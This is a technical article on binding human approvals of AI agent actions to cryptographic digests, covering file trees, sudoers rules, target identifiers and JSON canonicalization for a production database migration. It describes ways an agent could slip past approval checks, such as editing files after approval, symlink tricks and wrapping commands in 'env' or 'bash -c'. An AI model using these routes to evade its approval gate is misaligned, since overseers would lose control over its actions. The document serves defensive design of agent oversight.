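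Each record has to include the file's name. If someone swapped the contents of `customers.sql` and `orders.sql`, the set of file digests would stay the same, but S would change because each name would be paired with a different digest. The records should also note whether a file is executable, since that can affect what happens when a script tries to run it.

For five files, a flat list gives the same protection and is easier to read. The tree becomes useful when a project has thousands of files, or when many manifests share folders that rarely change.

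A Git commit ID is a ready-made digest of this kind, because a commit refers to a tree of files. The sample code from UT Austin checks the current commit again before execution. However, the commit ID doesn't cover uncommitted edits or files that Git ignores, which often include local settings. If the migration runs from a fresh export of the commit, those files cannot affect it, but the system should still compute its own SHA-256 tree because many repositories still use SHA-1.

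### Relative paths and symbolic links

The paths in a tree are relative to its root, so the manifest must also record where the root will be when the command runs. The system should not simplify those paths as text, because symbolic links can change which file a path refers to. For example, if `sql` is a symbolic link to `/data/sql`, the operating system follows the link before it applies `..`, so `sql/../settings.toml` opens `/data/settings.toml` instead of the `settings.toml` in the root.

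A tree can record a symbolic link as a name and the path it points to. If the path stays inside the tree, another entry covers the file's contents. If it leads outside, the root digest covers the path but not the contents of the file there. The system can refuse such links or copy the outside file into the tree.

*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that approvals in several assistants showed a link's name instead of the file it led to, and that the security company Wiz advised vendors to resolve links before asking for approval.

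The component that resolves a path must see the same files as the process that will use it. ASU makes paths absolute, but as Kodathala and colleagues explain, it resolves symbolic links only when the executor runs on the gateway's machine. If the executor runs elsewhere, the gateway could find a different link at the same path, or none.

The manifest needs two digests for each file the action will overwrite, one of the existing contents and one of the new contents. The first prevents an approved edit from erasing changes somebody else made while approval was pending.

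### Bazel's Action message

Bazel, a Google tool that builds programs from source code, can send individual build steps to other machines through its Remote Execution API. The API identifies each step by the digest of a structured record called an Action message. If a new request has the same digest as an earlier one, the server can return the stored result without running the step. An incomplete Action is harmful in much the same way as an incomplete manifest, because the server would treat two different steps as the same one.

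A comment in an early version of the format, Bazel's *remote protocol.proto*, gives the rule for choosing fields: they should be expected to define the result, and instructions that do not affect it belong elsewhere. The later documentation on pkg.go.dev (2024) shows how this works. The Action contains two main digests:

- `command_digest` identifies a separate Command message with the arguments, environment variables and working directory.
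- `input_root_digest` identifies the root of a Merkle tree of the input files.

The API has strict rules for the tree so that equivalent folders always get the same digest. Each entry has a single name instead of a longer path, no name appears twice in a folder, and the client sorts entries by the numeric codes of the characters in their names.

The Action also includes a timeout. Otherwise, a request with a short limit could receive a stored result from a longer run, which would hide that the limit was too short. The timeout also matters for an approval, because if the migration saves its work in batches and the runtime stops it after 30 seconds, the table may be left half changed.

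Bazel also has a useful way of supplying the files. The client uploads them to a content-addressable store, where each item's key is its digest. The server then puts the files from the tree in place on the build machine before the command starts. An enforcement point can do the same with the migration by copying the project into its own store when it builds the manifest, then creating a read-only folder from the files that R identifies just before launch. If the agent edits the original `orders.sql` after approval, the run is unaffected.

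When the digest stands for permission, the API needs stricter settings for hash functions and symbolic links. The API supports SHA-256 but also MD5, SHA-1 and Murmur3, which is not a cryptographic hash function. An approval system should accept only SHA-256 or an equally strong function. The API also lets a server either allow or reject symbolic links to absolute paths outside the input tree. According to the documentation, a build can depend on files the tree does not cover if these links are allowed, so an approval system should reject them.

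### Digests in sudoers

`sudo` is a Unix program that lets a user run selected commands under another account, often the administrator's. An administrator writes the rules in a file named `sudoers`. According to the manual page *sudoers(5)*, a rule can include a digest of the permitted program since version 1.8.7:

```
deploy  app-01 = (shop) sha256:<digest> /opt/shop/migrate --table orders
```

This rule lets the user `deploy` run `/opt/shop/migrate` as the user `shop` on the machine `app-01`, if the file has the right digest and the arguments are `--table orders`. If the administrator leaves the arguments out of the rule, `sudo` accepts any. The rule would then fix the program's contents but not its arguments, the reverse of the three-field manifest.

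Even if a program's digest is correct, another file can take the program's place between the check and the launch. Milburn (2015), in *race condition checking digests/checksums in sudoers*, reported that `sudo` had this problem because it verified the digest while matching the rules, then started the program in a separate step.

The `fdexec` setting, available since version 1.8.20, deals with this. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to that file even if someone moves the file or puts another one under its name. If a command has a digest, `sudo` by default runs it through the open descriptor instead of looking up the path again, provided the operating system supports this.

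The descriptor does not protect the file's contents. The manual warns that a user who can write to the program may be able to replace it after the check. According to a comment in Red Hat's bug tracker, executing an open file prevents someone from pointing the name at a different file, but file permissions must prevent edits to the contents.

For `python3 migrate.py`, this technique would protect the wrong file, because `sudo` hashes and starts the Python interpreter, which later opens `migrate.py` by name. Even a script that `sudo` starts directly will not find neighbouring files if it looks for them using its own name, which becomes something like `/proc/self/fd/4`. A read-only copy of the whole project avoids both problems, as long as neither the agent nor the migration's account can write to it.

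### Where should the list stop?

The script depends, directly or indirectly, on its imports, installed packages, the Python interpreter, system libraries and the operating system's kernel. A change to any of these could alter the migration, but the manifest needs to list only those that the agent, or anyone else the approval is meant to guard against, could change between approval and launch.

On this test, everything in `/srv/shop` belongs on the list, because a coding agent usually has write access to the project. So do any packages in a folder the agent can write to. The kernel usually doesn't belong, since someone who can replace it can also disable the enforcement point. If only the operations team can update the system libraries, the manifest can name the machine instead of including their contents, provided the approver trusts that team.

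Bazel has a similar limit. Under its API, the available system libraries and programs depend on each server's implementation. A client can request a certain kind of machine, but should make sure that every machine meeting the requirements gives the same result.

A container image can move the boundary further out at little cost. An image packages a program with its libraries and other files, and people usually refer to it by a tag:

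```
registry.example/shop-tools:stable             tag
registry.example/shop-tools@sha256:<digest>    image digest
```

The owner can move the tag `stable` to a new image at any time. The image digest identifies a document that lists the image's configuration and file layers by their own digests, so changing any packaged file changes the image digest. If the migration ran in a container, an image digest and R would together cover the interpreter, the libraries and the project. Folders that the runtime attaches from outside the container are not part of the image, so the manifest has to cover them separately.

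Large data files can be slow to hash. At 500 megabytes per second, a 100-gigabyte file takes 200 seconds, which may be acceptable before a migration but not before every command. If the file rarely changes, the enforcement point can copy it into its own store, hash that copy once and use it each time.

### When nobody can list the inputs

Some commands determine their inputs while they run. A build script may download packages, a program may load every plug-in in a folder, and a Git hook may run code that does not appear in the command. Recording which files a trial run opens helps to list the inputs, but another run may take a different branch and open other files.

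The enforcement point does not have to predict every file if it can restrict which files the process can access. It can start the command in a sandbox that contains only the listed files and has no internet access. If the manifest omits a required file, the program should then fail instead of reading an unapproved version. This resembles starting with an empty environment and adding only the approved variables. The sandbox doesn't work for a command that must fetch something new.

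According to *exec approvals advanced*, OpenClaw tries to record one concrete local file for a script or interpreter command, and it looks through common package-manager wrappers to find that file. If it can't identify exactly one, as with package scripts or code given on the command line, it denies the approved run. The page suggests instead using a sandbox, a separate machine, or a workflow that the operator explicitly trusts.

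OpenClaw's documentation describes its file check as best-effort, even for commands it accepts. For the migration, the check could detect a change to `migrate.py`, but recording that one file would not cover `db.py` or `orders.sql`. The refusal rule therefore guarantees only that OpenClaw has found one main file, not that it has covered every input.

A second option is to approve the command with the gap stated in the manifest, in a field such as `"not_covered": ["packages downloaded during the build"]`. The approver can then see the gap, and the agent cannot widen it later, but the approver still accepts a risk that the digest does not control. This is reasonable for a test build in a disposable sandbox. For a change to a production database, the system should refuse if the agent or an outsider can alter the uncovered inputs.

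Splitting the work into two steps often avoids the choice. The agent can first download its packages in a sandbox with no access to production. The system then hashes the resulting folder, and a person approves a second command that uses exactly those files. The download step still runs code that nobody has listed, but that code cannot reach the database.

### Targets and their identifiers

A digest cannot identify most targets, so the manifest needs an identifier that stays with the thing itself.

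| Target | Name that can change or be ambiguous | Identifier to record | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | A shop's display name | Merchant ID or full bank account number | The agent may have chosen the wrong payee from the start |
| Host | `app-01` | The server's public key, or the cloud provider's machine ID | Machines copied from one image can share a key |
| Database instance | `db-prod-01` | The provider's permanent resource ID | A replacement database has a new ID, so old approvals fail |
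| Email recipient | "Finance" in an address book | The full address | A mailing list behind the address can gain members |
| Cloud tenant | A local profile named `prod` | The account number or tenant ID | One tenant may contain both test and production systems |

A cloud tenant is one customer's separate area in a shared cloud service. A command often names a resource but not its tenant, which the program takes from the current login. If the login changes from the test account to the production account, the same command can delete a different database.

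One target can also have several names. When a `sudoers` rule specifies which account a command may run as, `sudo` compares user names as text, so it treats `root` and `toor` as different users even when both have the numeric ID 0. A rule that names `#0` matches both. An approval system that compared only names could fail to detect that two requests affect the same account.

A trusted component must look up each name in a directory that the agent cannot edit, record the resulting identifier in the manifest, and check at launch that the action uses the same target. Otherwise, the agent could pair a familiar name with a different account number.

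### Payees in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's open protocol for purchases by agents, records a user's permission to pay in a Payment Mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification requires each merchant entry to have a unique `id` and a human-readable `name`. A mandate for one finished purchase also contains a hash of the checkout, which ties the mandate to the contents of that purchase as well as to the payee's identifier.

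A user can also authorize payments in advance and list the allowed payees. The specification requires the eventual payee to appear in that list, but does not define when two merchant entries match. Its short example omits the required `id` and gives only a name and a website, so a developer who followed it too closely might compare display names.

Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of the reference implementation and found that it matched allowed payees by merchant identifier, so a merchant could not receive a payment just by using an approved merchant's display name. The sample approval card still summarized the payee by name, which is a separate display problem.

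A correct identifier does not help if the agent found the wrong merchant. ASU therefore also checks whether each recipient is new and can ask for approval if so.

### Recipients of an email

The manifest must include every recipient in an email's "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields. ASU treats every recipient, account, URL and path in a call as a target, whatever the argument's name. It also converts email addresses to a standard form before hashing.

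Mailing lists are harder to identify because an address like `finance@example.com` may stay the same while the list behind it grows from three people to three hundred. If the organization runs the list, the manifest can record the individual members. The UT Austin sample similarly works out the actual recipients again at execution and stops if they differ from those the person reviewed. If someone else runs the list and keeps its members private, the manifest can record only the address, and the approver should know that the membership isn't fixed.

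### The production database

In the migration, `db-prod-01` is only a network name, and an administrator could point it to another server. PostgreSQL gives each new installation a numeric system identifier, but standby servers and restored physical backups inherit it, so it does not reliably distinguish production from a copy. A cloud provider's identifier can be more precise. In Amazon's database service, for example, an instance keeps its resource ID when renamed, and restoring a backup creates an instance with a new ID.

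The enforcement point also has to ensure that the script connects only to the database instance identified in the manifest, because the script opens the connection itself. The enforcement point can get the approved instance's current network address from the provider and allow the process to connect only to that address. If a project setting points to another database, the connection fails.

The table's name has the same weakness as the server's. A PostgreSQL database can contain several tables called `orders` in different schemas, which are named groups of tables, and a setting determines which one PostgreSQL finds first. Someone could also rename the table and create another with the original name. The manifest can record the schema and the table's internal object ID along with the name.

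Even the right table may have changed since the approver considered it. The UT Austin sample uses preconditions, which are facts that must still be true at execution. For instance, a makeup quiz must still be unpublished and have no attempts. If a precondition no longer holds, the system stops and prepares a new request. A useful precondition for the migration is the version number of the database's structure, because running the same change twice could cause damage. The number of orders would be a poor choice for a busy shop, since every sale would invalidate the approval.

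Where possible, the target should check the condition as part of the operation, so there is no gap between the check and the change. Amazon S3, for example, lets a request include the expected owner's account number and rejects the request if another account owns the storage. The migration could check the structure's version inside the database transaction that makes the change, while holding a lock that blocks other migrations.

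### The file and target parts of the migration manifest

These fields would join the command part of the manifest. The labels in angle brackets stand for full SHA-256 digests.

```
{
  "files": {
    "program": {"path": "/usr/bin/python3.12", "sha256": "<P>"},
    "project": {"path": "/srv/shop", "tree_sha256": "<R>"},
    "packages": {
      "path": "/usr/lib/python3/dist-packages",
      "tree_sha256": "<K>"
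    },
    "not_covered": [
      "Python standard library on app-01",
      "system libraries and kernel on app-01"
    ]
  },
  "targets": {
    "tenant": {"provider": "aws", "account": "123456789012"},
    "instance": {"id": "db-EXAMPLE7K2M", "name": "db-prod-01"},
    "database": {"name": "shop", "object_id": "16402"},
    "table": {
      "schema": "public",
      "name": "orders",
      "object_id": "16731"
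    }
  },
  "preconditions": {"schema_version": "41"}
}
```

R is the root digest of the five project files, and K is the same kind of digest for the installed Python packages. The enforcement point presents its read-only copy of the project to the process as `/srv/shop`, so the working directory in the manifest stays valid. Neither digest covers the standard library, system libraries or kernel, because only the operations team can change them on `app-01`.

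The manifest keeps each target's name beside its identifier so that the approval card can show something readable. But if an administrator renames the instance while the approval is pending, the digest changes even though the target is the same.

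## Why can one action produce two different hashes?

A false mismatch, the refusal of a valid approval, can happen when someone renames the database instance or when two programs write the same manifest in slightly different ways.

A single false mismatch does little harm, since it only blocks the migration and prompts the developer again. But many false mismatches recur on every attempt. If the service that creates approvals writes a time limit as `10.0` and the enforcement point writes it as `10`, a second approval fails too, and the team can't run the migration until somebody changes the code. The quickest changes all weaken the check: leaving the field out of the manifest, comparing only the approval's identifier, or switching off the comparison for that tool.

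False mismatches also make real tampering harder to notice. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* explains that the recipient cannot tell a false mismatch from tampering. An operator who has traced ten refusals to number formatting will probably not examine the next one closely.

### Where the differences start

The standard JSON libraries of common programming languages disagree with each other. This is what four of them print by default for a record whose only field is the working directory `/srv/café&bar`:

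```
Python       {"cwd": "/srv/caf\u00e9&bar"}
JavaScript   {"cwd":"/srv/café&bar"}
Go           {"cwd":"/srv/café\u0026bar"}
PHP          {"cwd":"\/srv\/caf\u00e9&bar"}
```

All four lines are valid JSON for the same text, but each has a different digest. Python adds a space after the colon and replaces the accented letter with an escape, a code that stands for a character. Go escapes the `&`, and PHP escapes the accented letter and the slashes. A system that created manifests in Python and checked them in Go, using each library's defaults, would refuse every approval.

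### The rules of JCS

JCS allows only one form, which for this record is the JavaScript line. *RFC 8785* reuses the output rules of ECMAScript, the specification behind JavaScript, because most web browsers already implement them. It adds a rule for sorting the fields of every object, including nested ones. A JCS program also leaves out spaces between elements and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes.

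| JSON text as it arrives | JCS output |
|---|---|
| `{"cwd": "/srv/shop", "argv": []}` | `{"argv":[],"cwd":"/srv/shop"}` |
| `4.50` | `4.5` |
| `2e-3` | `0.002` |
| `1E30` | `1e+30` |
| `"\u20ac"` | `"€"` |
| `"\u000a"` | `"\n"` |
| `"\/srv"` | `"/srv"` |

For strings, JCS escapes only the quotation mark, the backslash and control characters such as line breaks. Every other character appears as itself.

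JCS treats every number as a double, the 64-bit floating-point format that most languages share, and prints the shortest run of digits that reads back as the same double. Values from 0.000001 up to just below 10^21 are written in ordinary notation, and smaller or larger ones with an exponent. Above 9,007,199,254,740,991, doubles can't represent every whole number exactly. JavaScript rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, but Python keeps it intact, so the two languages would hash different text. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require applications to write such numbers as strings. The migration manifest quotes the number in `"object_id": "16731"` even though it is small, because quoting every identifier is easier than checking which ones are safe.

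JCS sorts field names by their UTF-16 values. UTF-16 stores most characters as one 16-bit unit but needs two for an emoji. The grinning-face emoji has the Unicode number 1F600, and its first UTF-16 unit is D83D. One Hebrew letter in the RFC's test data has the number FB33. JCS puts the emoji first because D83D is less than FB33, while a program that sorts by Unicode number puts the Hebrew letter first. According to the Nora Foundation, implementers break this sorting rule more often than any other rule.

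Both methods give the same order for plain English field names such as `argv` and `cwd`. The difference can matter if a manifest uses file names as keys, because anyone who can name a file can then choose a key. The project's Merkle tree stores file names as values in a list, which JCS does not sort, but the designers must still state how to order the list.

JCS also accepts only I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON that forbids duplicate field names, broken Unicode and numbers that don't fit a double. An implementation must stop with an error on "not a number" or infinity, special values that some languages allow. A 2024 correction in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* recommends an error for minus zero as well, because JCS prints it as `0`.

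### Five pairs of manifests

Each row of this table describes one action in two ways. The byte columns show the part that differs, in hexadecimal.

| Difference | One version | The other version | Digests after JCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of fields: `cwd` or `argv` first | `7b 22 63 77 64` | `7b 22 61 72 67 76` | Same |
| `10.0` or `10` | `31 30 2e 30` | `31 30` | Same |
| `é` as one character or two | `c3 a9` | `65 cc 81` | Different |
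| No `stdin` field, or `"stdin":null` | no bytes | `22 73 74 64 69 6e 22 3a 6e 75 6c 6c` | Different |
| The list `["a","b"]` or `["b","a"]` | `5b 22 61 22 2c 22 62 22 5d` | `5b 22 62 22 2c 22 61 22 5d` | Different |

These commands print the digests for the number and the accented letter:

```
# a time limit of ten seconds, as Python writes it and as JCS writes it
printf '%s' '{"timeout_s":10.0}' | sha256sum
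printf '%s' '{"timeout_s":10}'   | sha256sum

# a folder named café, with é as one character and then as two
printf '{"dir":"caf\303\251"}'   | sha256sum
printf '{"dir":"cafe\314\201"}'  | sha256sum
```

A Python-only gateway can also produce two different hashes for the same time limit. Suppose it hashes the limit as `10.0` and sends the manifest to an approval page written in JavaScript. JavaScript doesn't distinguish `10.0` from `10`, so the page saves the limit as `10`. When the gateway loads the saved record, it serializes the limit as `10` and gets a different digest. With JCS, it would have hashed `10` both times.

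Unicode can represent `é` as a single character or as an `e` followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on screen. Converting such text to one agreed spelling is called Unicode normalization. Rundgren and colleagues rule it out in JCS and require every component to preserve strings as they are. This is the safe choice for Linux file paths, because the two spellings can name different folders in the same place. For an email's subject line, a designer may reasonably prefer one spelling. The system should then normalize the text before it builds the manifest and send the normalized text, so that the manifest describes what is sent.

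Empty values cause similar trouble. To give the migration an empty environment, a Python program would normally write `{}`. PHP writes `[]` for an empty array, and Go writes `null` for a map that nobody has initialized. The three short texts have unrelated digests:

```
{}     44136fa355b3678a1146ad16f7e8649e94fb4fc21fe77e8310c060f61caaff8a
[]     4f53cda18c2baa0c0354bb5f9a3ecbe5ed12ab4d8e11ba873c2f11161202b945
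null   74234e98afe7498fb5daf1f36ac2d78acc339464f950703b8c019892f982b90b
```

The designers can avoid this by making every field required and filling in defaults before hashing. If `stdin` is always present and `null` always means "no input", the field's meaning is unambiguous.

Deleting empty fields before hashing can erase a difference that matters, since an empty environment and an unspecified one may not mean the same thing. It also adds a rule that other implementers could get wrong. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), a draft standard for hashing structured records, describes a scheme called `jcs-n` that removed fields whose value was null, an empty list or an empty object, and then applied JCS. Mih and Sokolov withdrew the scheme in August 2026, after an audit found that 191 of 203 records came out byte for byte the same without the extra step and that only the reference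 implementation included that step.

JCS never reorders lists, because `["--table", "orders"]` and `["orders", "--table"]` are different commands. But the recipients of an email are usually a set, and an agent that retries may list them in another order, which changes the hash. The manifest's schema should mark which list fields are sets, and the builder should sort those before applying JCS. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agent decisions, does this with a list of required permissions.

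### Values inside strings

Storing a number as a string avoids differences in number formatting, but the same number can still be written as different strings. Schrock's draft represents payment amounts as decimal strings such as `"2400000.00"`. JCS would treat `"2400000.0"` as a different value, so a schema that uses decimal strings has to fix the number of decimal places.

Software can change how a date is written when it parses and reprints it. Rundgren and colleagues give an example in which a program reads the time `2019-01-28T07:45:10Z`, converts it to the language's own date type, and later prints it as `2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z`. This changes the digest even though both strings represent the same instant. In the same example, the large integer `"055"` comes back as `"55"`. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to keep the original string for hashing and convert a copy when they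 need to calculate with it.

ASU standardizes email addresses by converting them to lower case and international domain names to ASCII, as Kodathala and colleagues describe. A retry addressed to `Finance@example.com` therefore matches an approval for `finance@example.com`. General-purpose JCS software couldn't do this because it can't identify which strings are email addresses.

### When implementations disagree

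Kodathala and colleagues found a float problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose approval protocol also binds each approval to a digest. The toolkit prints floating-point numbers in Python's format instead of the one in RFC 8785. They calculated that three of five sample floats would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. A few values show how the formats diverge:

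| Value | Python | JCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | `0.25` | `0.25` |
| 10 as a float | `10.0` | `10` |
| One hundred-thousandth | `1e-05` | `0.00001` |
| 10^16 as a float | `1e+16` | `10000000000000000` |

The mismatch causes a refusal, so an attacker can't use it to run an unapproved action. Kodathala and colleagues rated the toolkit the strongest outside design they tested, and its documentation describes the float format. A company that runs only the Python version might never notice the problem. It would appear when the company added a verifier in Go or JavaScript, and only for some numbers, so this kind of bug is slow to find.

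One response is to ban floats from manifests. Mih and Sokolov did so in the July 2026 revision of their draft, mistakenly reasoning that JCS does not normalize `1.0` and `1.00`. JCS prints both as `1`. The September revision permits floats and correctly states that two conforming programs produce identical output if they read the number as the same double. Floats are still a poor choice for money because a double can't represent most decimal fractions exactly.

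AegisAgent, an approval system for agents, has software development kits for Python, Go and TypeScript that must compute the same hashes as its Rust gateway. Its *ADR-0003* (2026) records a custom scheme for this, `aegis-jcs-1`, which resembles JCS but sorts fields by Unicode number, writes `null` where an action has no resource, and rejects infinity and "not a number". The team rejected unmodified JCS because ready-made JCS libraries in different languages still disagreed on details such as unusual numbers.

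That complaint is fair for the libraries but less so for JCS itself, which fully specifies the number format and includes a table of difficult cases. AegisAgent's choice also has a drawback, because a developer who swaps in a standard JCS library will get different digests for the few manifests with certain unusual field names. Another scheme, *canonicaljson spec*, likewise sorts by Unicode number, so a design document that promises only "canonical JSON" doesn't specify which bytes to hash.

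Programs can also disagree after computing the same digest. Mih and Sokolov report that one team at a hackathon in Vienna in July 2026 entered a digest in a public log as 64 hexadecimal characters, but the log expected the 32 raw bytes those characters represent. Verification failed until the team switched to the raw bytes. Capital letters in the hexadecimal text or a prefix such as `sha256:` can also break a comparison. A stray line break in the input changes the digest itself. On most systems, using `echo` instead of `printf '%s'` to compute D1 adds this extra byte.

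### Hashing the stored bytes

A system can avoid canonicalization by serializing the manifest only once. The gateway creates the manifest, stores the exact bytes, and hashes them. After approval, it loads those bytes, checks their hash, and runs the action from them. It doesn't matter whether the bytes contain `10` or `10.0`, because the gateway never serializes the number again.

DSSE, a signing envelope used by tools that protect the software supply chain, works this way. Its name stands for "Dead Simple Signing Envelope". The signer signs the payload's exact bytes together with a label for their type and the length of each part. For the 92-byte manifest behind D1, the signed text would begin like this:

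```
DSSEv1 16 application/json 92 {"argv":["python3","migrate.py",
```

The lengths mark where the type ends and the payload begins, so nobody can move text from one to the other. The envelope carries the payload in base64, which survives transport unchanged, and the recipient checks the signature before interpreting the JSON.

Hashing the raw bytes has the fewest rules to get wrong, but every component must preserve those bytes exactly. PostgreSQL's `jsonb` type, for example, discards spaces and does not keep the order of fields, so a manifest stored that way comes back with different bytes. AegisAgent rejected this method because a proxy that rewrites the JSON in transit would break approvals without improving security.

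The bytes also change if the agent retries the migration with its fields in another order, even though the action is the same. The system can accept the pending approval's identifier and ignore the resubmitted arguments, but then it can't recognize the same action submitted without the identifier.

It must also be clear which bytes are hashed. Mih and Sokolov include a method called `as-transmitted`, which hashes bytes without canonicalizing them, but they allow it only where a published specification names the exact byte sequence. A phrase like "the payload bytes" isn't enough, because it could mean the JSON before or after base64 encoding.

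### Canonicalizing the data

With JCS, components can store and send the manifest however they like. Anyone who has the data can recompute the digest, including an auditor who receives it years later from a different database. The manifest also stays readable as JSON, which is a large part of why AegisAgent preferred a JSON scheme to CBOR, a compact binary format that also has canonical forms.

The drawback is that every program that computes a digest must implement the canonicalization rules correctly. Signatures in XML, an older data format, often failed because programs interpreted its intricate canonicalization rules differently. Rundgren and colleagues argue that JCS should avoid this problem because JSON lacks namespaces and default values, two of the features that complicated XML. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. At the Vienna hackathon, two independently written JCS implementations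 computed the same digest for the same record, and four codebases produced the same bytes wherever they had declared the same rules.

A gateway can also combine the two methods by canonicalizing the manifest once, storing the resulting bytes, and executing from them. An error in number formatting then can't block an ordinary approval, and the gateway can still use JCS to recognize a retry. ASU does roughly this with its stored descriptor.

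### Canonicalizing the meaning

Under JCS, running `git push` in a shell and calling a Git library produce different hashes, even if both publish the same code. Some designers want them to share a hash, so they canonicalize the action's meaning instead of its text.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that converts each request into a canonical action before authorizing it. The paper traces three versions of an email request. One has its fields in a different order, and another has a trailing space in the body and an extra metadata field containing only a null. All three produce the same hash, whereas JCS would give the version with the space and the null a different one. In a benchmark, a determinism test with 10,000 repetitions also produced a single hash. The median canonicalization time was 0.42 milliseconds. These results show that the conversion is fast and consistent,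 but they do not show that only equivalent requests share a hash.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) covers a wider range of requests, from shell commands and browser actions to software library calls. A parser turns each request into a short record. For publishing code, the record might give the program as `git`, the operation as `push`, the category as deployment and the target as a branch. It also lists the affected systems and whether the action is reversible. The system hashes selected fields of this record and ties the approval to the hash.

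Wang's main argument is that an agent can evade a rule that blocks one exact command by putting `env` or `bash -c` in front of it. This is a strong reason to match commands by meaning when a system decides what to block or when to ask a person, but a weaker one for approvals. When an approval covers only the exact text, a reworded command has no approval, so a system that requires one will refuse it. Matching by meaning in that case saves a prompt but adds no protection.

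Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, each written for four kinds of runtime, for a total of 384 variants. CAVA gave rewritten forms of an action the same identity, while rules based on a command's raw text or first word failed when a wrapper was present. But Wang wrote the scenarios, and the comparison methods are weaker than hashing a structured manifest, so the results don't show that an approval system would gain by replacing JCS with CAVA.

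The enforcement point can't execute a record of meaning such as "push, deployment, main branch". It has to run the original command, which contains details that the record may omit. Somebody must also maintain a parser for every tool. If an update changes how the parser classifies a command, the command's digest changes too.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a later design that uses CAVA's action records, moves back towards exact approvals. Each approval covers one concrete action, and a changed payload needs a new one. Wang also cautions that the action record contains a field for the runtime, so two runtimes with the same approval rules may still compute different digests. The same `git push` could have one digest in a shell and another in a browser.

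In Schrock's draft, approval depends on the exact JCS digest of the action. To check later whether a record from another protocol describes the same action, the draft uses a separate mapping that compares their meanings. The party relying on the comparison must fix that mapping in advance, and a missing or lossy mapping never counts as a match.

| Change to the request | Stored bytes | JCS | Meaning |
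|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in another order | New digest | Same digest | Same digest |
| Null metadata field added to an email | New digest | New digest | Same digest in Faramesh |
| Trailing space added to an email | New digest | New digest | Same digest in Faramesh |
| `env` placed before a command | New digest | New digest | CAVA aims for the same digest |

For the production migration, JCS with stored bytes is the better choice. Meaning-level records are more useful one step earlier, where they help a policy classify an oddly worded command as a migration that needs a person's approval.

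### Test vectors

A test vector is a sample input with the exact output that a correct program must produce. Teams need test vectors because two programs can agree on thousands of ordinary manifests and still differ on the next one. The RFC supplies test data for sorting, a table of numbers, and a complete example with its bytes in hexadecimal. The JCS project provides a larger file of sample numbers.

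AegisAgent keeps one set of test vectors for all four of its languages. Its automated tests compare the bytes each language produces every time someone changes the code, so a disagreement blocks the change before it reaches users. Comparing bytes is more useful than comparing digests because it shows where two outputs first differ, not just that they differ. Each new language implementation has to reproduce every rule before AegisAgent will release it.

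The history of `jcs-n` shows how such tests can mislead. The July draft reported that all four codebases in Vienna used `jcs-n`, but the later review found that only the reference implementation deleted empty fields. The others probably agreed with it because their records had no empty fields. A good set of vectors therefore needs awkward cases: an emoji as a field name, numbers just below and just above 10^21, both spellings of `é`, and a null field beside a missing one. It also needs inputs that every program must reject, such as a manifest with two `argv` fields.

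### Version numbers

Even a correct set of rules may have to change, and any change alters some digests. AegisAgent puts the version in the scheme's name. If the team finds a case that `aegis-jcs-1` doesn't cover, it will publish `aegis-jcs-2` and leave the old rules untouched, so that existing approvals and records remain verifiable. Mih and Sokolov likewise forbid editing an entry in their list of schemes or reusing the name of a withdrawn one.

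The version can also go into the hashed bytes. IETF's *APS* (2026), a draft format for agent "passports", puts a label ending in `V2` and a zero byte in front of the JCS output before hashing. ASU includes the tag `ASU-APPROVAL-v2` in the data that the approver's phone signs. For the migration, the calculation could be

d = SHA-256("ACTION-MANIFEST-V1" ‖ 0x00 ‖ C(M)),

where C is JCS, M is the manifest and ‖ joins byte sequences. If the label were only stored beside the digest, someone could relabel an old approval and have the enforcement point interpret it under new rules. With the label inside the hash, an approval made under version 1 can't match a digest computed under version 2.

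An upgrade therefore invalidates every pending approval unless the enforcement point keeps supporting the old rules for a while. If approvals expire after 15 minutes, as in the UT Austin sample, the enforcement point can drop the old rules 15 minutes after the last approval made under them. Auditors need those rules for as long as they keep the records.

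## How can two different actions produce the same hash?

Canonicalization prevents false mismatches by treating some different records as the same, such as `10.0` and `10`. If it merges records that differ in substance, it creates a false match. An approval for the `orders` migration could then also permit the `customers` migration, and the log would show a valid approval.

Two different actions can produce the same hash for five main reasons: missing fields, ambiguous encoding, lossy normalization, disagreement between parsers, and a weak or shortened hash. A stronger hash function helps only with the last.

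### Missing fields

If the hash leaves out something that the action depends on, two different actions can share a digest. Etcheverry and Ives (2026), in *Action Reference*, propose an identifier that would have this problem if someone used it for approvals:

action_ref = SHA-256(JCS({agent_id, action_type, scope, timestamp}))

For the migration, the hashed text could look like this:

```
{"action_type":"db.migrate","agent_id":"deploy-agent","scope":"db-prod-01","timestamp":"2026-12-05T10:00:00.000Z"}
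```

The four fields don't include the table, so `action_ref` stays the same if someone changes `orders` to `customers` while the request is pending.

This is acceptable for the draft's purpose, which is to let separate systems match their records of the same action without sharing a database. For example, a policy gate, a payment service and an auditor can each compute the same `action_ref` and look it up in their logs. The draft handles arguments with separate digests. An auditor compares the digest recorded before execution with one recomputed from the receipt afterwards, so the check can reveal a changed argument but can't prevent it from taking effect.

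The draft also defines an `authorization_ref` for the decision. It is a hash of the `action_ref`, the authorized scope, the time of the decision and the policy's identifier. It doesn't include a digest of the arguments either, so an enforcement point that checked only `authorization_ref` would still accept the `customers` migration.

The scope can be any text, so a developer could include the table in it, as in `db-prod-01:orders`. That would fix this example, but the scope would also need the script, the environment and everything else in the manifest. The draft forbids using a hash of the whole request as the scope, because an auditor could no longer recompute the identifier from four readable values.

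*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines another `action_ref` with the same four kinds of information but different field names, such as `agentId` instead of `agent_id`. The two drafts therefore produce different digests for the same action, but neither digest distinguishes `orders` from `customers`.

Hashing only the arguments can also give different actions the same hash. For example, `{"table":"orders"}` has the same digest in a test account and in production. Partly for this reason, Toraman forbids using a digest of the parameters alone as the action's digest. The NOA digest combines the parameter digest with the tenant, the action's name, the authorization record and other values, in an object with exactly ten fields. The NOA digest is also meant for matching records, but its construction shows how to include the arguments with their context.

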